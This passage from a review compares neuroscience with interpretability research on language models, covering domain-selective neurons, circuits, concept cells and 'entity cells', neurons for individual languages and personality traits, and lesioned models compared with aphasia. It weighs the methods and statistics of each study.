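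The researchers then took the neurons selected for one task and tested whether they mattered for another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the alternative version of the same problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The size of the effect varied by domain:

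| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), so the evidence for separate neurons is weakest there. Social reasoning is also one of the two areas where Jamaa and colleagues found no such evidence.

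The comparison with the brain is also indirect. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner.

### Shared wording and the GPT-2 comparison

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. To find out whether this overlap explained the results, Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, ranging from word counts to sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They then used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups.

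The groups the algorithm formed from neuron overlap closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Groups based on sentence embeddings scored 0.39, and those based on word counts scored 0.12. Being in the same domain also predicted greater neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure of similarity. This effect was much smaller when they controlled for sentence embeddings (0.14) than for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

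The controls covered the prompts but not the answers. Neurons that favour particular numbers could contribute to many arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic. Neurons that favour numbers in general are less of a concern because both answers in an arithmetic pair are numbers, so these neurons would not help the model choose between them.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3% to 9% of the time for the three kinds of reasoning. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer for both versions.

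GPT-2's neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The prompts alone therefore do not produce all four groups. However, attribution patching finds little signal in a model that answers both versions of a prompt the same way. This could explain the missing groups, so the comparison is weak evidence that the groups appear only once a model can reason.

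### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least five ways, and researchers have tested only some of these separately:

| Difference | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Difference in activity | Estimated effect on the answer | No |
| Units | Outputs of transformer blocks | MLP neurons | No |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value from the alternative input | Yes |
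| Share of units ablated | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Stimuli | 10 stories or 100 sums per condition | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task | In part |

Han and colleagues tested the effect of the replacement value in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Setting language neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points on non-language tasks. With values from the alternative input, the losses were 19.6 and 0.4 points. Zeroing still shows the separation, but the loss on language tasks is much smaller because zeros don't give the model evidence for the wrong answer. Zeroing social neurons reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points on non-social tasks. An effect that small would be hard to detect across the 11 language models that Jamaa and colleagues tested.

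The share of units ablated also affected the results, but not enough to explain the disagreement. In the same model, replacing the top 1% of neurons reduced accuracy by 29.0 points within a domain and 6.2 points across domains.

Having only ten stories per condition was a more serious problem. Even if no unit had a real preference, the top 1% would have an average d-prime of about 1.2 on those stories. With 100 stimuli per condition, that average would be about 0.4. But the mathematical localizer used 100 sums per condition and still failed, so a shortage of stimuli cannot fully explain the failures.

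*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger social localizer, with 1,400 stimuli, on 20 models. Some of its target and control items used the same story and differed only in the question. In one story, a computer glitch changes a player's generous offer into an insulting one, and the model has to say either what the other player believes or how much money that player receives. Like Jamaa and colleagues, the researchers recorded the outputs of transformer blocks and set the selected units to zero.

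This time, ablating the social units harmed social reasoning slightly more than ablating control units did. In the study's statistical model, ablating the social units had an effect of 0.25 on social tasks, 0.06 more than ablating the controls. About three-quarters of the damage therefore came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones. The extra harm came mainly from two of the four sets of stories.

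The social units may not be specific to social reasoning. Ablating them harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where, about as much as it harmed social reasoning. Many false-belief stories are about objects that have moved, so the localizer may partly select units that track objects. Tsvilodub and colleagues also ranked units by absolute t-value, recorded activations only at the last token, and chose controls with t-values near zero. These changes, as well as the extra stimuli, may partly explain their better result.

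The contrasts used to find the units may be the main problem. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* applied similar localizers to a single model and found an average d-prime of 1.39 for language units, 0.54 for multiple demand units and only 0.15 for social units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ranked block outputs by activity and set them to zero, and zeroing grammar units did more harm than zeroing random ones. This approach can therefore find units that matter when the contrast is tight, such as that between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

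False-belief and photograph stories differ in many ways that may not affect a model's answer. A localizer selects units that respond to any of these differences, while attribution patching leaves out units with no estimated effect on the answer. This is probably an important reason for the disagreement, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would apply both rankings to the same units, using the same models, stimuli and tests.

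### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can do a task almost as well as the whole model, even when the rest of the model receives misleading input. They used this method to find parts that are sufficient for a task, not merely necessary for it.

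The study covered five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "keys" or forming the plural of an invented word. The others tested what people use language for, such as remembering which box contains an apple or naming a country's capital. The researchers ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks with a more accurate version of attribution patching, then added the highest-ranked ones until the circuit's faithfulness reached at least 0.85:

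faithfulness = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m − m(0))

Here m is the whole model's performance, m(C) is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and m(0) is its performance when every part receives misleading input.

The overlap between circuits provided little evidence of a separate system for language. The median overlap was 0.15 between two language-form tasks and 0.11 between a language-form task and one of the other tasks. Every circuit included every MLP block, which suggests that all the tasks depend on some common components. Excluding the shared connections reduced the median overlap across all pairs of tasks only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10.

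Running one task's circuit on another task gave clearer evidence of a division. The median faithfulness, or share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered, was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks from different groups. An algorithm that grouped tasks by these scores put all five language-form tasks together. Circuits that overlap little can still partly work on each other's tasks if the few connections they share are especially important. However, the scores were low even between tasks in the same group.

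The overlap results conflict less with those of Han and colleagues than they seem to. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the circuit study's figures. The match could be a coincidence, since the studies used different models and units. But a circuit has to include everything needed to do a task, so its general-purpose parts may make the specialised ones harder to detect.

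### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether grammar has a common set of units by comparing the units they had selected for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. No unit in any model was selected for all 67, which is evidence against a general-purpose set of grammar units.

The main exception was agreement, where one word's form depends on another. Verbs agree with their subjects ("the actresses stand"), determiners with nouns ("these dishes"), and pronouns such as "herself" with the person they refer to. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other grammatical phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. The patterns were broadly similar in Russian and Chinese, although some kinds of agreement there showed little sign of shared units.

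Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words rather than to agreement. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another that kept the sentence grammatical, the units that responded to the change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. That is only slightly lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. They interpret the first difference as evidence that agreement units mainly reflect grammar.

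These findings affect how to interpret the "language" neurons in Han and colleagues' study. Five of their eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those are versions of determiner–noun agreement, so the high overlap within the language domain could come mostly from neurons for agreement. It would not be surprising if ablating those neurons left arithmetic intact, and the result is weak evidence about neurons involved in understanding a sentence. Han and colleagues also examined only MLP neurons, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that relationships between distant words mainly involve the outputs of attention blocks.

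Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated each phenomenon's units and measured the effect on that phenomenon, but they did not test whether ablating the units for one kind of agreement harms another. When they ablated 5% of units instead of 0.5%, most of the damage no longer depended on which units they chose. Han and colleagues also found that larger ablations were less specific. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating 0.05% of neurons did 12.9 times as much harm within a domain as outside it, but ablating 5% did 2.6 times as much.

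## Neurons selective for one person, place, trait or language

Some brain cells respond to something much narrower than faces or grammar, such as a single actress. Researchers recently reported neurons in a language model that seem to respond just as narrowly, to Barack Obama or Paris, and similar searches have found candidate neurons for nouns, personality traits and individual languages. In each of these studies, researchers also altered the neurons to test whether the model depends on them.

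### Cells that respond to one person

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala, in eight people with epilepsy (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). First, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers quickly identified which pictures had made a cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of the person or thing in each of those pictures, showing each picture six times.

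The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the researchers could not separate. Here, "cell" refers to either. Only 132 cells responded to at least one picture, by a strict criterion of five standard deviations above their resting activity. These cells responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different pictures of the same thing: 38 to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

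One neuron fired to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third fired to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Its response therefore matched what the patient believed the building to be.

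No simple visual feature can explain why a cell responds to both a face and a written name. Only eight of the 132 cells responded to both, though the researchers did not test names in every session. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports later recordings in which 314 cells responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, and the paper calls only those 86 "concept cells". *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that the firing of cells in this region can reveal which person a patient is looking at, but generally not which picture of that person.

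### How many concepts one cell serves

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents one person. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two different people or things, and the researchers could show only about 90 pictures in a session. If a cell responded to just one of the thousands of things a patient knows, those pictures would have been very unlikely to include that thing.

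Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let *a* be the share of all the things a person can recognise that make a given cell fire. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, and the cell responds to r of S pictures, the probability density of *a* is

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, r) × aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

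where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures from S, and the exponent s in the last term is the same number as S. For a cell that responds to one of 100 pictures, the most likely value of *a* is 1%. In someone who recognises 10,000 things, that cell would respond to about 100 of them, even though it looked like a detector for one.

Waydo and colleagues extended the method to whole recording sessions to include cells that never responded. From 1,425 cells in 11 patients, they estimated that a cell responds to 0.54% of stimuli on average. In an adult who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. A typical picture would activate about five million of the region's roughly one billion neurons.

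The true share could be lower, because many cells near an electrode stay silent throughout a session and patients saw mostly familiar things. But if half of the unresponsive cells have some other function and should be left out of the calculation, the estimate rises to 0.9%.

The method also assumes that all cells are equally selective, which fits the data poorly. At 0.54%, about 16 cells should respond in a typical session. Only about eight did, yet they responded to almost as many pictures as the model predicted for all 16. The cells that respond may therefore serve more concepts than the average suggests. Waydo and colleagues also raise the possibility that the cells signal how familiar or recent something is. A cell might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking.

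### Memory rather than vision

Concept cells belong to a different system from the FFA and PPA. Neighbouring cells in a face-selective region share a preference, so fMRI can detect it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, point out that neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things, so a scan would not reveal a cell's preference for Jennifer Aniston. Concept cells also respond late, about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, whereas the monkey face cells in the code-switching experiment responded within 100. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, take the timing and selectivity of responses as evidence for further processing stages within the medial temporal lobe itself.

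Brain damage can also impair one of the two systems and spare the other. Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could no longer form new memories, but he performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. People therefore probably don't need concept cells to recognise what they see.

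Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that the cells are building blocks for memories of events. A cell that fires to one person may start firing to another after the patient meets the two together. They show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. This pattern looks more like a personal association than a category.

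Another research group has suggested that some of these responses reflect visual similarity between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the group showed each picture only once, used a threshold of two standard deviations, and found responses that came too late to reflect perception. The dispute partly concerns Quian Quiroga's own earlier work, but single presentations and a low threshold would allow many false positives.

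Evidence that concept cells contribute to memory is mostly correlational. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024) found that these cells fired more while patients were learning an item's location if the patients later remembered it. The higher firing could help form the memory, or it could reflect closer attention, which would improve memory anyway.

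### Entity cells in language models

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched language models for single MLP neurons that give access to what a model knows about one person, place or thing. They call these neurons entity cells, by analogy with grandmother cells. Most of their results come from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. They chose 200 well-known entities, including 48 people, 82 places, and some films and television series.

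For each entity, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, in standard deviations. They then ranked the neurons by

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with both quantities taken over the prompts about that entity. The top-ranked neuron became the candidate entity cell.

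This score puts great weight on consistency. A neuron with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 121, but one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 900. Yona and colleagues used two prompts per entity, which they list as a limitation. Among half a million neurons, some will give nearly the same value twice by chance. Squaring the mean also discards its sign, so the highest score can go to a neuron whose activation reliably falls when the name appears.

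The results were still too orderly to be noise. In 99% of cases, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, compared with about a fifth if top neurons were chosen at random. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron as the correct spelling. The short and full names of the FBI also shared a top neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages. When the model was trained further to follow instructions, the top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities.

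The researchers suppressed a neuron by multiplying its activation by a negative number. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and the bottom reference point is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. Multiplying the Obama neuron by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression clearly impaired recall for the matching entity without destabilising the model.

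Yona and colleagues then tried to restore knowledge by activating a neuron. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the X token a pattern averaged over many entities. They then set one neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is its value in the average pattern, v its usual value for the entity, and α the strength. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

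With the real name present, the model got 109 of 262 questions right by this measure. Activating the matching neuron restored 63.3% of those answers, compared with 1.8% each for another entity's neuron and for the average pattern alone. Using up to five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

The result is less impressive because the intervention was so strong. For each entity, Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 and kept the best. An α of 200 moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average value as the name would. The researchers acknowledge that choosing α separately for each entity may inflate the result, although the gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is probably too large for this alone to explain. The task was also easier than open-ended writing, where Wu and colleagues found that clamping one neuron failed to produce its concept.

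Other models gave weaker results:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, entities that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo succeeded on the activation test about as often as Qwen2.5, but far fewer of its neurons qualified for the test. Suppressing OLMo's Obama neuron also impaired recall about Trump. In all four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were more spread out and tended to be in deeper layers. Different spellings, acronyms and translations led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time.

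### Comparing entity cells with concept cells

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 changes the residual stream four times as much as silencing the neuron would, and it reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution. The model might therefore fail even if other neurons could have supplied the identity on their own.

Yona and colleagues state that the procedure reverses the sign, and they checked that the model still wrote fluently and knew about other entities. These checks make general damage an unlikely explanation. The paper also calls the neurons necessary, but the checks do not justify this, because the count of 131 does not come from simply silencing the neurons.

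The stability score also does not test whether a neuron is silent for other entities. It compares an entity only with general prompts, so a neuron that responded equally to Obama and 50 other politicians could still rank first for Obama. The published list has 197 different top neurons for the 200 entities, so the method did not just find a few neurons that respond to any famous name. Wrong neurons also failed to restore answers, which is further indirect evidence of some selectivity. But the paper does not report how strongly each neuron responds to the other 199 entities, the comparison that made concept cells remarkable.

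The three shared neurons may each respond to a word, whatever it refers to. One is shared by Japan and the Empire of Japan, one by Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one by Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded at the last token. Suppressing the Troy neuron passed the test for Troy but not for Helen. The opera-house cell was also shared by two different things, but the patient believed they were the same. The results for misspellings and translations, however, show that at least some entity cells respond to more than one string of letters.

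Concept cells come at the end of a long chain of visual processing, so early layers are a surprising place to find their counterpart. Yona and colleagues address this by describing the neurons as access points, where the model turns the pieces of a name into an identity that later layers use to retrieve facts. The contrast with the brain comes partly from the input, because a sentence already contains the name, while a person looking at a photograph has to work out who it shows. None of the tests used pictures, so the neurons were shown to tolerate only different spellings, a much narrower range than the photographs, drawings and names that a concept cell responds to.

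Concept cells and model neurons also differ in redundancy. If five million cells respond to a typical picture, losing one concept cell should make no noticeable difference. In contrast, a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can have a large effect, at least when researchers reverse its output.

Other factual knowledge in language models appears to be less localised. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as "is the mother of" or "is the CEO of", whoever the fact is about. They studied two Llama-2 models and counted every output of the three weight matrices in a feed-forward block as a neuron. For each of 12 relations, they set the 3,000 most selective neurons to zero and tested the models on 50 facts about entities they had not used to select the neurons.

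Accuracy fell for most relations, but almost never to zero. Removing the "father" neurons also impaired answers about mothers, which is unsurprising because the two sets shared 2,053 neurons and the questions involved many of the same people. Removing the neurons for a star's constellation impaired answers about which continent a landmark is on. In other cases, removing one relation's neurons improved answers about another. A selective set can therefore contribute to several kinds of fact and interfere with others.

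### Neurons for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that help a model choose the grammatical class of the next word. They gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences from a large collection of British English. So that only one class fitted, they kept only sentences whose original next word and ten continuations by another language model all belonged to the same class.

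The researchers ranked MLP neurons by attribution. Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in ten steps and averages the gradient:

attribution = a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀) / 10

Here a is the neuron's actual activation, and each g measures how quickly the probability of the word class changes with activation at that step. Averaging the gradients helps when an effect levels off. If a neuron has already raised the probability as far as it can, the gradient at its actual activation is close to zero, even though increases at lower activations raised the probability.

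For each class and layer, Saki Norouzi and colleagues took the 100 neurons that most often ranked highly, then kept those whose appearances depended on the class. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling all of them changed the class of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for an equal number of random neurons:

| Class of the original next word | Changed after disabling selected neurons | Changed after disabling random neurons |
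|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons clearly affect the next word much more than random ones do, but it is less clear that their effect is specific to grammar. Any ablation that made the model choose different words would often change the word class too, and the researchers selected these neurons for their influence on the output. Nouns may have changed least because a damaged model tends to produce nouns by default.

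The researchers draw a parallel with evidence that the brain processes different word classes in partly different places. Their ablation removed the neurons for all four classes together, so it does not test that parallel. A proper test would remove only the noun neurons and check whether the model can still process verbs, then do the reverse.

A classifier used the identities of the neurons with the highest attribution scores to predict the class of the next word, with an average accuracy of 84% across layers and 91% in the last one. Predicting the class from ordinary activations would have been more convincing further support, because attribution scores measure each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct class and so already contain information about the answer.

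### Neurons for personality traits

Harada and Hamada tested whether changing trait-selective neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct alters how the model classifies personality statements. The model read an item from a personality questionnaire and had to name the trait it described, such as extraversion. The neurons are therefore involved in recognising descriptions of traits, which is not the same as giving the model a personality.

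The researchers changed the top 30% of MLP neurons in layer 16, raising those for a chosen trait to the top of their usual range and lowering those for the correct trait to the bottom. For some traits, this switched the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the trait from the residual stream, to the chosen trait in more than 80% of cases. The setup partly guarantees this result, because the neurons write directly into the stream that the probe reads.

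The model's own answers were harder to change. Altering neurons in layer 16 alone had almost no effect. Altering the top 30% across the whole model (more than 130,000 neurons) switched the answer to the intended trait about half the time for the most responsive trait and less often for the others. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead. Harada and Hamada suggest that the rest of the model compensates for the altered neurons. Another possible reason is that many of the altered neurons have little effect on this task, since a set that large must include many with only a weak preference.

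### Neurons for one language

Language-specific neurons show most clearly that a neuron can be active for a category without being causally important to it. One common method selects neurons by how often their activation is positive in each language. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) cites a study by Le and Li (2026), which found that intervening on neurons chosen this way had almost no language-specific effect.

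*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes how the method can miss a language-selective neuron. A neuron might be positive for 90% of tokens in every language but have an average activation of 3 in English and 1 in the others. The method finds no preference because the frequencies are identical, even though the neuron's activation distinguishes English well. The study instead compared the full distributions of activations across languages and selected the neurons whose distributions overlapped least. It replaced the English neurons' activations with their average in the other languages, a milder change than reversing them.

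Prediction error on English Wikipedia text rose by 1.47 nats. An increase of 1 nat makes the correct next token about 2.7 times less probable on average. Replacing the activations of neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

Some measures of activity do identify neurons with very large, specific effects. Armstrong and colleagues measured each neuron's average activation size on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, then calculated the share that came from each. In three models, they set the top 2% of neurons for each language to zero and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The remaining damage averaged 1.82 to 3.37 nats in the matching language and close to zero in the others. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons caused 8.58 nats of damage in Chinese, enough to make the correct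 token about 5,000 times less probable, but only 0.013 in English.

Several differences could explain why activity was a better guide here. Armstrong and colleagues measured the size of activations rather than how often they were positive. They also removed far more neurons, about 9,200 per language in Mistral-7B, whereas the older method selected about 4,600 for seven languages combined in Llama-3.1-8B. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity, so the damage is unlikely to come from the outliers that complicate the search for a language network.

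The same procedure did not find comparable neurons for school subjects. Among 939,008 neurons in the three models, none had more than 60% of its activity in one of four subject areas, whereas 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons met the same threshold for the four languages. A classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85% of the time. Removing a subject's neurons harmed that subject up to 2.4 times as much as the others, so the paper's description of the damage as "flat" is a little too strong, though the contrast with languages is large.

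Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so learning one language changes weights repeatedly that the other seldom uses, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures of text. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where a model prepares its next token, so some of them may contribute more to producing words in a language than to understanding it.

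Neurons that clearly prefer one category can also affect performance on tasks outside it. Removing neurons selective for code lowered accuracy on English mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing neurons selective for Chinese lowered accuracy on these problems by 10 points, although neither the questions nor the answers were in Chinese.

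## Damaged language models compared with people with aphasia

Ablation experiments usually measure how much accuracy a model loses. Neurologists also look at what kinds of mistakes people make after brain damage, and several research groups have now tried this with language models. They damage a model and compare the mistakes in its text with those made by people with aphasia.

### What symptoms reveal about the brain

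Clinicians classify aphasia by whether a person speaks fluently, understands others and can repeat what they hear. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes four types. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out function words and endings, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little of substance, use wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly. People with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating what they hear. People with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, have trouble finding words.

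A single type of aphasia is weak evidence of how the brain divides its work, since a person who loses grammar but not word meaning may simply find grammar harder. The contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia is more informative, because difficulty alone cannot explain why some people lose mainly grammar and others mainly meaning. Neurologists took this pattern, called a double dissociation, as evidence that partly separate brain systems handle grammar and meaning. They applied similar logic to patients who can still reason after losing language.

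However, crossed deficits do not prove the existence of separate modules. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite two early studies on this point in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. In 1991, Hinton and Shallice damaged a small network and reproduced errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read "apricot" as "peach". In 1993, Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage can produce crossed deficits in a network without separate modules.

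For example, suppose one kind of word depends 70% on one set of connections and 30% on another, and a second kind depends on them in the opposite proportions. Destroying the first set harms the first kind more, and destroying the second set harms the second kind more, even though both kinds use both sets.

The early networks were built to imitate particular human errors. Language models were not, so a close match with aphasia would be more surprising.

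### Models with Broca-like and Wernicke-like damage

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. The researchers replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers and measured how this affected the model's performance on tests of grammar and sentence meaning.

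The researchers then damaged the most important experts together, except for a few that ranked near the top for both tests. The Broca-like model lost about 100 grammar experts, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 57% on the grammar test, where guessing gives 50%. The Wernicke-like model lost about 110 meaning experts, and the correlation between its judgements of meaning and people's fell from 0.57 to 0.09.

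When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the Broca-like model produced the phrase "classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". A patient with Broca's aphasia answered "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." Both answers are repetitive, but the patient named the ingredients without forming a sentence, while the model kept repeating one word.

The two groups of experts were also less distinct than their names suggest. Of the 1,024 experts, 1,020 lowered the grammar score when damaged individually and 551 lowered the meaning score, so at least 547 affected both. The researchers report only how each kind of damage affected its corresponding test, so their scores do not show a double dissociation.

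Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, chose experts differently. They trained one copy of OLMoE on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 from people with Wernicke's aphasia. They scored each expert by

score = Σ |g × w|

where w is a weight, g is the gradient of the training error with respect to that weight, and the sum covers all the expert's weights and every training step. A high score means that the expert was heavily involved in learning to imitate the patients, but an expert that matters for all text could also score highly. The researchers applied the same method to MLP neurons in OLMo, a similar model without experts.

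The researchers damaged between 0.5% and 2% of the units, or at most about 20 experts in OLMoE. They then gave the models the text-only items of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100, where a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. The intact models scored about 94 to 95. Damaging the selected units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random units.

This score measures how severe an aphasia is, not which type it is. In OLMo, Broca-targeted and Wernicke-targeted damage ended up lowering it by similar amounts. A classifier assigned 80% to 95% of texts to the intended type, but those texts came from the models trained to imitate patients, not from the damaged ones. The evidence that the damaged models had different types of aphasia is a few example replies. After Broca-targeted damage, OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with "Yes", which is too short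 to support a diagnosis.

### One symptom list for models and people

Roll and colleagues ran a stricter test by scoring models and people on the same list of symptoms. They used five models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They made 2,528 lesions in total, each by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one of the seven weight matrices in a layer. Four of these matrices belong to the attention block. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the block draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the feed-forward block.

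The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a trip or repeat the word "catastrophe". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of recorded speech, with 1,000 texts for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

Attention and feed-forward damage had slightly different effects. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of outputs after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. In matched comparisons, unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage than after attention damage, and false starts were 1.0 point more common. None of the other large differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of symptoms. Roll and colleagues conclude that attention damage particularly affects fluency and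 the sounds of words, but they count false starts as a fluency symptom, and these were more common after feed-forward damage.

Across all 21 symptoms, the difference between the two kinds of damage was reliable but small, about as large as the effect of one step in severity. A classifier that identified the kind of block damaged from the resulting symptoms was right about 55% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Roll and colleagues found similar effects when they replaced weights with their overall average instead of zero. But that average is almost zero, so this check barely tests for side effects of zeroing.

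The location of the damage mattered more clearly. Missing function words, missing word endings and short, simplified phrases were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and problems with meaning were also concentrated in the first half of the network. Sound errors and hesitations peaked with damage about 60% of the way through, and damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers may handle the details of producing text. The late peaks should be interpreted cautiously, though, because each symptom was scaled to its own maximum and sound errors were very rare.

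### How the symptoms differ from human ones

One comparison used only connected text, such as stories and descriptions. The table shows how often the average symptom in each group appeared:

| Symptom group | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Sounds | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
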